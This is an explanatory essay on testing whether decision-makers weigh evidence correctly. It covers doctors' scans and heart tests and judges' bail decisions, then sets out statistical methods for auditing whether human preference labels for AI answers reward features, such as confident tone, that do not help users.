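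A direct comparison would be misleading because doctors chose which patients to scan. If doctors scan everyone who has had recent surgery, but scan other patients only when they look very ill, the two groups might have equal rates of clots. Surgery would then seem unrelated to clots, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the doctors overweighted it. Abaluck and colleagues correct for this with a selection model, a method associated with the economist James Heckman, which estimates the decision to scan and the result of the scan together. The method requires many decisions from each doctor, so they kept only doctors who had ordered at least seven scans.

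They found that doctors give too little weight to several recognised risk factors, including some in the standard scores for clot risk. Doctors also scanned Black patients less often than others, although Black patients had a higher risk. And doctors scanned too many patients already diagnosed with another condition that has similar symptoms. When such a patient arrives short of breath, the condition already diagnosed is the most likely explanation, but the doctor may order a scan anyway.

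A doctor can weigh every feature correctly and still scan too many people by setting the threshold t_d too low. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that 84% of doctors set it too low, meaning that the costs of scanning their least risky scanned patients exceed the benefits. The estimate depends on the assumed cost of a scan, value of treatment and rate of false positives. They calculate that if no doctor scanned too many patients, the number of scans would halve and the total benefit would rise by 60%. Correcting the weights instead would raise the net benefit by more than 300%, mostly because doctors would find clots that they now miss.

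The weak point of these model estimates is u, because insurance claims record diagnoses and procedures but not how a patient looked that evening. If a doctor doesn't scan a seemingly high-risk patient because of something reassuring at the bedside, the records will make a sensible decision look like a misjudged weight. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) raise this objection to the earlier work. They argue that a departure from a risk model doesn't by itself establish an error, because nobody knows what the scan would have found in the patients who never had one.

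### Heart attacks: too many tests and too few

Their own study tracks what happened to those patients. It covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015 and examines which patients doctors test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into those arteries and injects dye. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke. Some patients have a stress test first, which is cheaper but delays treatment if there is a blockage.

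Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm on two thirds of the data to predict the result of a test, using only information that existed when the doctor decided. They then used the remaining third to look for groups of patients for whom the doctors' decisions differed from the algorithm's predictions. They judged who was right by what happened to those patients, not by the predictions.

For patients who had a test, the result is on record. A group is over-tested if

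share of positive tests < cost of a test / (benefit of treatment − cost of treatment)

with health benefits converted into money. On average the tests looked worthwhile, at $89,714 for each year of life saved. But that average mixed together very different patients. When the researchers sorted them by predicted risk, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life, which is a common limit for what counts as good value.

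Untested patients have no result, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer show why it is a mistake to assume that they would have resembled tested patients with similar records. They had electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for some patients but left the recordings out of the algorithm so that they could stand in for what doctors know but records omit. Adding the recordings lowered predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients and for every one of the highest-risk patients who had gone untested, which means the doctors had often seen something reassuring.

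The researchers counted serious heart problems in the thirty days after the visit. Among high-risk patients whom doctors had neither tested nor treated, the rate was well above the level at which clinical guidelines call for testing, and a third of these events ended in death. Many of these patients never had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors normally order on the slightest suspicion. Doctors may have recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for an invasive procedure, though that would not explain the missing electrocardiograms.

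Some emergency shifts test more than others, and patients don't choose who is on duty when they fall ill. The researchers therefore also compared similar patients seen by high-testing and low-testing shifts, allowing for the hour and day of arrival. On average, patients seen by high-testing shifts did no better. But high-risk patients seen by those shifts had 41.9% fewer heart attacks and arrhythmias and 34.7% fewer deaths over the following year than those seen by low-testing shifts. Their extra tests cost about $46,000 per year of life saved. This comparison is the study's best evidence because it doesn't require the algorithm to know everything the doctors knew. It does assume that the shifts differ only in how much they test, and patients' recorded characteristics do look similar across shifts.

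Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't equals 61% of the number who were. Profit alone can't explain why doctors test too many low-risk patients and also too few high-risk ones. The researchers prove in a simple model that doctors who judged risk accurately but profited from testing would test too many people and never too few. Doctors who test less than their colleagues test fewer low-risk patients, but they also test fewer high-risk ones, so paying every doctor to behave like them would save money but leave more heart attacks undetected.

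None of this yet identifies an overweighted feature. To find one, the researchers hold predicted risk fixed and ask which symptoms still affect the decision:

chance of a test = a + b × predicted risk + c × symptom

If doctors responded to a symptom only as far as it signalled risk, c would be zero. A positive c means that doctors test patients with the symptom more than its link with blockages warrants. This is another form of the ratio comparison, since a doctor who followed risk alone would give every feature a choice weight proportional to its outcome weight. Its practical advantage over comparing weights one by one is that the risk prediction can account for complicated interactions between features, while the auditor still gets one number per symptom.

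According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, doctors overweight conspicuous features such as demographics and symptoms, especially symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack. Doctors particularly over-test patients with chest pain, which is both conspicuous and stereotypical. Their decisions also follow a much simpler pattern than the outcomes do. They seem to attend to a few prominent facts and ignore the rest, which would lead them to overweight some features and neglect others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reasonably call this evidence on the causes suggestive. A doctor learns more from hearing a patient describe crushing pain than a database records as "chest pain", so some of the extra testing may respond to real information. The low yield of tests on these patients counts against that explanation, but the experiment with shifts doesn't vary symptoms, so it can't test the explanation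 directly.

### Bail and the model of the judge

Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York, where a judge decides whether an arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The aim of these decisions was unusually narrow, because state law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Sentencing would have been a poor choice because judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a better prediction of reoffending would show little about the quality of the sentence.

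The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict failure to appear from age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

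This result could also come from judges who know the risk but dislike jailing people, which is the threshold problem again. To separate leniency from misjudged risk, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that a defendant's judge depends largely on who is working that day. They divided judges into five groups by leniency and compared groups that had worked in the same courthouses, months and days of the week. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges rank defendants by risk, the second group's extra detainees should be the riskiest of the people the first group releases. All of them could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The rest came from throughout the range of risk.

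The comparison also avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because it doesn't require guessing what defendants jailed by the lenient judges would have done if released. The researchers knew what the defendants released by those judges did, so they could start with that group, simulate jailing some of them in order of predicted risk, and count the failures to appear that this would have prevented.

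They then trained a second algorithm on the same features to predict the judge's decision, without using data on how defendants behaved. This is the model of the judge from Tucker's equation, with decision trees instead of a weighted sum. The table compares this second algorithm with the second most lenient group of judges and with the algorithm that predicts risk.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Reduction in failures to appear from jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% reduction |
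|---|---|---|
| The judges themselves | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| A model of the judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| A model of defendants' risk | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

A model that imitates the judges makes better decisions than the judges do. This might be partly because it averages many judges. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. Whatever makes a judge depart from his or her usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's manner in court, seems on balance to make the decision worse. In Tucker's terms, C is too small to compensate for the inconsistency.

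Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise this noise, but the table suggests that the weights matter at least as much. The gap between the judges and the model of the judges shows how much they lose by responding to things outside the records. The gap between that model and the risk model shows how much they lose by misusing the facts in the records, and it is at least as large on both measures. "Noise" may also be slightly misleading, because a judge who always jails defendants who avoid eye contact is consistently overweighting a feature that nobody wrote down.

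The current charge is one feature that is recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and algorithms and describe a further result from the 2018 version of the bail study. Judges are most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge is minor, and they tend to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it is serious. The charge is the most prominent fact in a bail hearing, much as chest pain is in an emergency department.

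Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated using the risk model to rank every defendant. At the judges' own release rate, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could jail 42% fewer people with no more failures to appear. These estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, 58% of the reduction in failures to appear and 44% of the reduction in jailing would remain. A similar simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties across the country found smaller reductions, of 18.8% and 24.5% respectively.

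Judges may care about more than the law tells them to. Ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, so the algorithm didn't cut missed court dates by allowing more violent crime. The gains didn't depend on jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants, because they were almost as large when the number of those defendants jailed was limited. Judges might also have considered defendants' families and jobs, which was harder to rule out because the data didn't record them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges changed their decisions to follow the guidelines more closely, which they would have had little reason to do if they had already been balancing risk against everything else they cared about. This is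 weak evidence, because people also follow guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

Later work is less favourable to algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring tool that many American courts use, and found that the tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did. In a randomised trial, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made neither more nor fewer errors than judges who didn't. A difference between a person's judgments and a model's is evidence against the person only if the model is good, and the tool in that trial was much cruder than the algorithm in the bail study.

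Angelova and colleagues (2025), whom the review also covers, found that a minority of judges do better than the algorithm when they overrule it. To learn why, they collected extra facts from the case reports. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The study includes only 62 judges, but it is an example of overweighting that appeared only after somebody measured the right feature. An average over all the judges would also have hidden the fact that some of them used the same files well.

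### Testing judges without knowing their aims

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) begins by showing that we cannot prove a judge mistaken without assuming something about what the judge wants. If a judge's aims may depend on every recorded feature of a defendant, any pattern of decisions is consistent with some set of aims. For example, a judge who releases high-risk defendants over forty may hate jailing people over forty. Any pattern can also be explained if we assume nothing about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the judge could have had private information that justified jailing them.

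A test is possible if two conditions hold. First, some recorded features must matter to the judge only as signs of risk. For example, the auditor might allow a judge to be more lenient towards the young, but assume that past failures to appear matter only because they predict future ones. Second, there must be some limit on how badly the jailed defendants could have behaved if released. Beyond these conditions, the judge may have any aims and any private information.

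To see how the limit works, suppose a group of defendants have the same race, age band and predicted risk. The most lenient judges release 95% of the group, and 8% of the group are released and miss court. Even if the remaining 5% would all have missed court too, the total would be no more than 13% of the group. A stricter judge releases 80% of an equivalent group, and 7% of the group are released and miss court. The 20% she jailed could therefore include at most another 6% of the group who would have missed court, which is 30% of those she jailed (6/20).

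Suppose that in a second group of the same race and age, but with worse records, 45% of the people she releases miss court. She has then made a mistake, however she feels about jailing people. Even given everything she saw in the courtroom, some of the people she released had a risk of at least 45%, and some of those she jailed had a risk of 30% or less. If she accepts a risk of 45%, she should have released those lower-risk people too. The test checks for this kind of misranking within each set of defendants whom the judge is assumed to have no reason, except risk, to treat differently.

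Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. They concluded that at least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases make systematic mistakes in predicting who will fail to appear. This doesn't necessarily hold for the other 240 judges in the sample. The share of judges who fail the test depends on what it allows to affect their aims directly. It is 20% if only race and age may, and 32% if only race and a felony charge may. Both figures are corrected for the false alarms that come from testing 25 judges at once. Without the correction, about half of the judges fail.

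Rambachan's test needs fewer assumptions than the earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues because it examines each judge separately. He points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pool the judges, so they have to assume that judges share the same aims, apply them to every kind of defendant, and have equally good private information. Because his test assumes less, it can miss mistakes, since a judge whose rankings are poor but could still be justified will pass.

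The remaining assumption could be wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the records omit. If having a family made some defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to jail them, her decisions could fail the test even if she predicted their behaviour correctly. So a failed test means either the judge misjudges risk or the auditor has misdescribed her aims. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several descriptions of her aims, which makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

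The judges who failed consistently responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants, which means they underweighted the recorded signs of risk as a whole. All the largest violations involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and when the researchers tested only the middle of the range, every judge passed. The test does not show which feature, if any, the judges relied on instead. An auditor would still need something like the analysis of chest pain or of the current charge to find that out.

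Where judges make these errors also affects what a court should do about them. Rambachan estimates that letting a statistical rule make only the decisions at the extremes, where the errors occur, would produce results at least as good as now and up to 20% better, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the harm of jailing people. If the rule made every decision, the effect would depend on how society weighs those two harms, and under some weightings the results would be up to 25% worse.

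## How is the test run on preference labels?

Preference labels, unlike hospital and court records, stop at the choice, so the auditor has to collect the outcomes separately. The audit has five steps:

1. Fix one list of features and one way of measuring each.
2. Fit a choice model to preference labels.
3. Fit an outcome model with the same features to separate data on the same kind of request.
4. Compare the relative weights in the two models, allowing for their uncertainty.
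5. Find new pairs on which the models disagree, then check what raters choose and which answer works better.

In an invented example, a company has an AI assistant that helps people with spreadsheets, and an auditor suspects that the company's raters reward a confident tone too much. The auditor uses two features: confidence, which a language model scores, and accuracy, which a spreadsheet expert scores. The outcome is whether a user finishes the task within ten minutes.

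### One list of features, two sets of data

The auditor should settle the list of features before seeing any weights. With thirty features and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look overweighted by chance even if raters weighed everything correctly. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a study of the explanations that forecasters write for their predictions. They preregistered their main analysis, listing sixty reasoning patterns and a hypothesis about how each relates to accuracy.

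A unit of each feature must also be the same size in both models. Hou and colleagues measured the features of cited answers in standard deviations, which works well within one dataset but can mislead when comparing two. If accuracy varies twice as much in the outcome data as in the labels, standardising each dataset separately would double accuracy's weight in the outcome model, even though the same gain in accuracy would help users no more.

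We also have to decide whether to include features that raters couldn't detect. Our raters can paste each formula into a spreadsheet, so accuracy belongs on the list. Raters who couldn't check accuracy could judge only by tone. If confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, confidence would have a weight of about 0.6 instead of 0.1 in an outcome model without accuracy, because confident answers would more often be right. That model is the fairer standard for raters who can't check, while the full model is better for estimating how much their choices harm users.

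For the outcome data, the auditor takes new pairs of answers from the same pool of spreadsheet questions and recruits new people. One user gets answer A and another gets answer B, at random. The model for each user is

log-odds(user succeeds) = difficulty of request + v₁·confidence + v₂·accuracy

where the v's are outcome weights. The auditor keeps only the requests on which exactly one of the two users succeeded. For those requests, the difficulty cancels out and

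P(the user with A succeeded) = σ(v₁·Δconfidence + v₂·Δaccuracy)

This has the same form as the choice model, with Δ again meaning A's value minus B's.

Random assignment matters because people who choose different answers also differ in other ways. Experienced users might pick the more accurate answers and then succeed because of their experience, so the estimated effect of accuracy would include the effect of experience. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in a study of AI-written plans for answering maths and trivia questions. Users said which of two plans they expected to help more, then received one at random.

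Randomly assigning answers does not randomize their features, so unmeasured features can distort outcome weights as well as choice weights. To isolate the effect of confidence, the auditor would have to randomly assign two versions of an answer that differ only in how confident they sound.

### Why the raw weights can't be compared

Suppose the two models give these weights:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence ÷ accuracy |
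|---|---|---|---|
| Choice weight | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Outcome weight | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The two numbers for accuracy, 0.6 and 1.2, are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that raters give accuracy half the weight it deserves.

A rater's overall impression of which answer is better depends on the answers' confidence and accuracy, and on many things the auditor hasn't measured. The label records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly, so the data provide no unit for the impression. Logistic regression supplies one by assuming that the unmeasured part has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.8. Each coefficient therefore expresses a feature's effect relative to how much the unmeasured part varies.

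The size of a coefficient depends on the assumed unit. Probit regression, for example, is closely related to logistic regression but assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), logistic coefficients are roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times as large as probit coefficients fitted to the same data, although both describe the same behaviour.

Carina Mood points out in *Logistic Regression* (2010) that leaving a variable out of a logistic regression changes the other variables' coefficients, even if the omitted variable is unrelated to the others. Suppose our raters also respond to humour, which is unrelated to confidence or accuracy. If differences in humour shifted the log-odds of a choice with a standard deviation of 3, leaving humour out would shrink weights of 0.8 and 0.6 to roughly 0.4 and 0.3. Leaving users' skill out of the outcome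 model also shrinks its weights, but not necessarily by the same amount. Mood concludes that researchers can't straightforwardly compare such coefficients across samples or across models with different variables.

Buis (2015), in the talk *Logistic regression*, replies that such comparisons are often legitimate. He has a point if the auditor only wants to predict how the odds of a choice change with confidence, given the listed features. In that case, 0.8 is the right number. But that doesn't help determine whether raters balance confidence and accuracy correctly, because the gap between 0.6 and 1.2 could arise from choices being noisier than outcomes.

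Ratios solve this problem because the shrinkage affects both weights in a model about equally. In the humour example, 0.4/0.3 is still 1.33. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a survey of electric vehicle users in the UK, had the same problem. It related opinions on battery swapping to two answers on different scales, one about what people would buy and one about the role they expected swapping to play. It standardised the effects and compared ratios, which removes any common scaling factor.

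In the spreadsheet example, raters treat a unit of confidence as worth 1.33 units of accuracy, but it is worth only 0.08 units to users. Relative to accuracy, raters therefore give confidence sixteen times the weight that outcomes justify.

Taking the ratio of the weights on confidence and accuracy cancels only a factor that multiplies both. If the omitted feature were correlated with confidence, it would change the weight on confidence more than the weight on accuracy, and the ratio would be wrong.

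### How certain is the gap?

Both ratios are estimates. A standard way to find the uncertainty of a ratio r = w₁/w₂ is the delta method, which works out how far r would move if each weight moved by a typical amount of sampling error:

SE(r) ≈ (1/|w₂|) · √(SE₁² + r²·SE₂² − 2r·Cov)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two weights, and Cov is their covariance. If the auditor has 2,000 labels and 500 usable outcome comparisons, and confidence and accuracy vary independently with bell-shaped distributions, the 95% interval is about 1.07 to 1.60 for the choice ratio and about −0.08 to 0.25 for the outcome ratio. These intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the ratios.

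The delta method is unreliable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. The auditor can avoid dividing by calculating

D = (choice weight of confidence × outcome weight of accuracy) − (outcome weight of confidence × choice weight of accuracy)

which is zero when the proportions match. In the example, D = 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 1.16.

Raters don't necessarily overweight a feature that is statistically significant in the choice model but not in the outcome model. In one of Balepur and colleagues' regressions, the variety of words in a plan had a weight of −0.60 for users' preferences and −0.54 for helpfulness, and only the first was significant. The helpfulness weight was much less certain, but that isn't evidence that variety mattered less for helpfulness.

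A gap as large as the one in the spreadsheet example is easy to detect. A smaller gap needs more data. Suppose both outcome weights were 0.7, making the outcome ratio 1. With 2,000 labels, the auditor would have at best a 68% chance of distinguishing the choice ratio of 1.33 from 1, however many outcomes they collected, because the estimate of the choice ratio would be too uncertain. With 10,000 labels, about 1,900 usable outcome comparisons would give an 80% chance. If half of all requests end with exactly one success, collecting those comparisons would take 3,800 requests and 7,600 users.

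The test is affordable for short tasks. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on a study with 4,388 attempts to follow a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. An audit that measured whether people still remembered a lesson six months later would cost far more. These calculations treat every label as independent, so they overstate the precision of the results if a few raters supplied most of the labels. The auditor can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole raters instead of single labels and refitting the models each time.

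### A second form of the test

Instead of comparing ratios, the auditor can put the outcome model's score into the choice model, next to confidence. The score is

S = 0.1·confidence + 1.2·accuracy

and the new choice model is

P(rater picks A) = σ(0.5·ΔS + 0.75·Δconfidence)

If raters valued confidence only as far as it helps users, the score would account for all of confidence's influence, and confidence's own weight would be zero. Here the score accounts for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the original choice weight of 0.8, which leaves an unexplained weight of 0.75. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this form when they included predicted risk alongside a symptom such as chest pain.

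With two features, the two forms are the same model written differently. The unexplained weight is the choice weof confidence minus the weight the outcome ratio would justify, or 0.8 − 0.6 × (0.1/1.2) = 0.75. The auditor could instead put accuracy next to the score. The score would then get a weight of 8 and accuracy a weight of −9, and the model would make exactly the same predictions. "Raters overweight confidence" and "raters underweight accuracy" therefore describe the same finding, and the labels give no reason to prefer either description.

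The forms differ when the list of features is longer. An auditor who includes only the score and confidence in the model assumes that raters weigh every other feature in the right proportions. If raters also overweight length, and confident answers tend to be long, some of the unexplained weight on confidence will be due to length. The auditor can check this by adding length as a separate term.

The test also works in reverse, with the choice model's score in the outcome model. Abaluck and colleagues took this approach with lung scans, by asking which features still predicted a positive result among patients whom doctors were equally likely to scan. For the spreadsheet assistant, the choice score is 0.8·confidence + 0.6·accuracy, and the outcome model becomes

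P(A gives the better outcome) = σ(2·Δ(choice score) − 1.5·Δconfidence)

The negative weight means that when raters find two answers equally attractive, the more confident one tends to work less well.

The outcome score in the choice model is itself an estimate, and it will be a poor guide to what helps users if the auditor has few outcomes. The choice model will then give the score too little weight and may attribute some of the score's influence to confidence, which can make raters appear to overweight confidence when they don't. The auditor can resample the outcome data and refit both models to see how much the unexplained weight depends on errors in the score.

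### Pairs on which the models disagree

The comparison so far uses the models' coefficients, so it depends on the models being roughly right. The last step is to check both models on pairs that were not used to fit either one.

If answer A is one unit more confident than answer B and half a unit less accurate, the choice model gives A a lead of 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so raters should choose A 62% of the time. The outcome model gives A a lead of 0.1 × 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so A should give the better outcome 38% of the time. If the features vary independently, the models rank the two answers in opposite orders on about 27% of pairs.

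The auditor collects new labels and new outcomes for pairs like this one. About 130 independent labels would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 62% preference from an even split, and the outcome comparison needs a similar number of usable pairs. If raters prefer A and users do better with B, the auditor has evidence of a gap between preferences and outcomes that doesn't depend on interpreting any coefficient. If raters prefer B, the choice model is incomplete, perhaps because raters penalize confident mistakes more heavily than a weighted sum allows.

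The auditor must select the pairs by their features alone. Selecting pairs in which raters had chosen the worse answer would guarantee a gap, because some such pairs occur by chance.

Predictions on new pairs can be much less accurate than in the example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI answers with what they reward. It estimated feature weights from the first turn of conversations and used them to predict choices in later turns. The weights predicted 54.8% of 17,908 choices, compared with 50% for guessing. With so many pairs, chance can't explain the difference, and the weights for length, relevance, coherence and refusals kept their direction. But in the later turns people compared two answers from the same AI model, and those answers probably differed little on the measured features. An auditor who can choose the pairs should pick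 ones that differ more on those features.

### Correlated features and curved effects

When features tend to occur together, it is harder to tell which one influences the choice. The usual measure of this overlap is the variance inflation factor, which is how many times as much data the auditor needs to estimate a feature's weight as precisely as if the features were unrelated. Hou and colleagues checked that all their factors were below 2. A correlation of 0.8 between confidence and accuracy would give a factor of 2.8.

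Measurement error in the accuracy scores can make confidence look less overweighted than it is. Suppose confidence has a correlation of 0.5 with true accuracy, and half of the variation in the expert's accuracy scores is noise. Confidence then carries information about accuracy that the scores miss, so it gains weight in both models. The outcome ratio would rise from 0.08 to about 0.86 and the choice ratio from 1.33 to about 3.8, so confidence would appear overweighted by a factor of about 4.4 instead of 16.

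In this example the noise hides most of the gap. It couldn't create a gap, because if raters weighed everything in the right proportions, equal noise would distort both ratios equally. Noise could create a false gap if the two datasets had different amounts of it or different correlations between features, which is another reason to draw both datasets from the same pool of requests and measure the features in the same way.

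The linear models also assume that an extra unit of confidence has the same effect in every answer. More plausibly, a confident tone helps users when the answer is right, because they get on with the task, and harms them when it is wrong. A linear outcome model would average these effects and might well give a weight near 0.1, which is inaccurate in both cases. The auditor can add a term for confidence multiplied by accuracy, or use a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, that can learn such interactions without the auditor specifying them.

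A flexible model has no weights to put into a ratio, but its predictions can serve as the score in the second form of the test. The auditor should score each pair with a model that didn't train on it, since flexible models can partly memorise their training data. Flexible models also need more outcomes, which are the expensive part of an audit. With only a few hundred outcomes, a linear model with one or two carefully chosen interactions is probably better.

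### How close have published studies come?

No published study appears to have run the full audit on preference labels for AI answers. Balepur and colleagues come close. They randomly assigned plans and regressed both preference and helpfulness on the same five features, but they don't report testing whether the two sets of weights differ.

*Represented but misread* (2026) applies Tucker's lens model equation to language models' own judgements instead of human labels. After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, all the models in the study treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that feature had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). The models ignored first-person pronouns, which were the best single clue (a correlation of −0.33).

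Karvetski and colleagues came closest to comparing people's weights with outcome weights, in a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Forecasters explained their predictions in writing, and other forecasters rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the predicted probability. The researchers later scored each forecast by how much better or worse it was than the median of recent forecasts on the same question.

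Karvetski and colleagues fitted two linear regressions to 5,190 explanations, one predicting the average rating and the other predicting accuracy. The features in both were the square root of the word count and 50 reasoning patterns that a language model had scored. To compare the regressions, they divided each weight by the sum of the absolute weights in its model. In the spreadsheet example, this would give confidence a share of 57% (0.8/1.4) in the choice model and 8% (0.1/1.3) in the outcome model. Shares allow an auditor to compare many features at once, but each share depends on which other features are in the model. Adding a feature that only raters care about would reduce confidence's share of the choice model, even if its ratio to accuracy stayed the same.

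Length had the largest weight in the rating model and a small negative weight in the accuracy model. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in the accuracy model, where it predicted lower accuracy, but almost no weight in the rating model. The raters therefore overweighted length and failed to penalise extreme confidence. They did tend to get the direction of each feature right. When the researchers took each feature separately, its correlation with ratings tended to agree with its correlation with accuracy (r = 0.45 across features), but the two sets of regression weights hardly agreed (r = 0.06).

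That last figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. The features predicted ratings well, but accuracy depends heavily on chance, and random errors in the 51 estimated weights would lower the correlation even if the true weights matched fairly well. The raters were also following a checklist of good forecasting practice rather than guessing who would be right. The explanations they rated were written by people, so the results may not apply to choices between two AI answers.

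The same paper includes a second dataset of 42,809 explanations, with ratings for how much each helped readers update their own forecasts. These ratings predicted accuracy better than the tournament ratings did, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.07, and slightly better than a score based on the reasoning patterns. But length was again the feature most strongly related to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.53. Whether these raters overweighted length depends on how well it predicted accuracy in this dataset.

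## Do people prefer the AI answers that serve them best?

The raters in the forecasting tournament judged explanations that people had written, but several experiments have recorded both a preference and an outcome for text written by AI systems. Most of these experiments test whether people prefer the answer that works better, without fitting weights to features. The outcomes range from solving a puzzle within three minutes to finishing a research project after three months.

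### Plans for maths and trivia questions

For their study of AI-written plans, Balepur and colleagues recruited 126 people from university courses and online forums to answer 300 questions through an interface called Planorama. Half were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that require several facts. GPT-4o had answered all 300 incorrectly without a plan. For each question, one of four AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B or Llama 3 405B) wrote two plans that broke the question into steps without giving away any answers.

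Users first chose between the two plans or declared a tie. The interface then randomly assigned them one of the plans and revealed it one step at a time. They then had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths questions and web search for trivia.

Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer. The researchers therefore had to separate the quality of a plan from the skill of the people who happened to receive it. They used item response theory, a method for scoring exams, in which

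P(user answers correctly at the first try) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the result depends on skill. A similar equation models how long correct answers take. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower β is more helpful.

The table shows how often various predictors picked the more helpful of the two plans, with a tie counting as half.

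| Predictor | Maths (150 pairs) | Trivia (150 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help a person more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models (lowest to highest) | 51.3 to 60.0% | 50.7 to 53.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success when following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The users' results are therefore hard to distinguish from random guessing, and GPT-4o's small lead over them may be luck.

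Balepur and colleagues also tested whether five features of the plans could explain the results: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the wording of the question, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. Together, these features accounted for about 12% of the variation in preferences in maths and 14% in trivia, but none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and 5% in trivia. The researchers conclude that superficial cues bias users, who like short plans and, in trivia, plans that repeat the words of the question.

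The trivia results partly contradict this. Plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step helped people answer trivia questions, and users preferred them. The choice weights were −0.08 for each extra step and −0.04 for each extra word per step, a ratio of 2. The outcome weights were −0.20 and −0.07, a ratio of about 3. The weights are rounded too coarsely to compare the ratios closely, but they are not evidence that users overweighted the number of steps relative to the number of words. In maths, the preference for fewer steps had no visible benefit.

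Some of these mistaken preferences are easy to understand. One maths question was about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games. Most users preferred a plan that works with the season's totals and divides at the end, the more familiar method. Only 30% of the people who received that plan succeeded, while everyone succeeded with the plan that divides first and works with the figures for a single game. Another question asked for the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton. Users preferred the plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit", but several people who typed that phrase into the search tool landed on the page for the wrong film.

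These examples come from the 129 questions on which most users preferred the plan that scored as less helpful. Seven to nine people tried each plan. If every plan gave its users a 65% chance of success and seven people tried each, a gap as wide as the one in the basketball question would still appear by chance in about three of the 300 pairs.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A label that says which plan is more helpful will sometimes be wrong if it rests on so few attempts. Let a be the share of pairs in which users truly prefer the more helpful plan, and let r be the chance that the label ranks a pair correctly. Preference and label agree when both are right or both are wrong. If errors in the label have nothing to do with users' preferences, then

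observed agreement = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If users are right 80% of the time and the label is right 70% of the time, they will agree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, so people who choose well would look only a little better than chance.

| True agreement | Label right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| 80% | 56% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
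| 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

A value near 70% is plausible for Planorama. If 80% of users would succeed with one plan and 70% with the other, and seven people try each, the better plan has more successes about 66% of the time (splitting ties evenly). With true rates of 80% and 60%, this rises to 79%. The study's label also uses response times, which should make it somewhat more reliable than one based on success alone.

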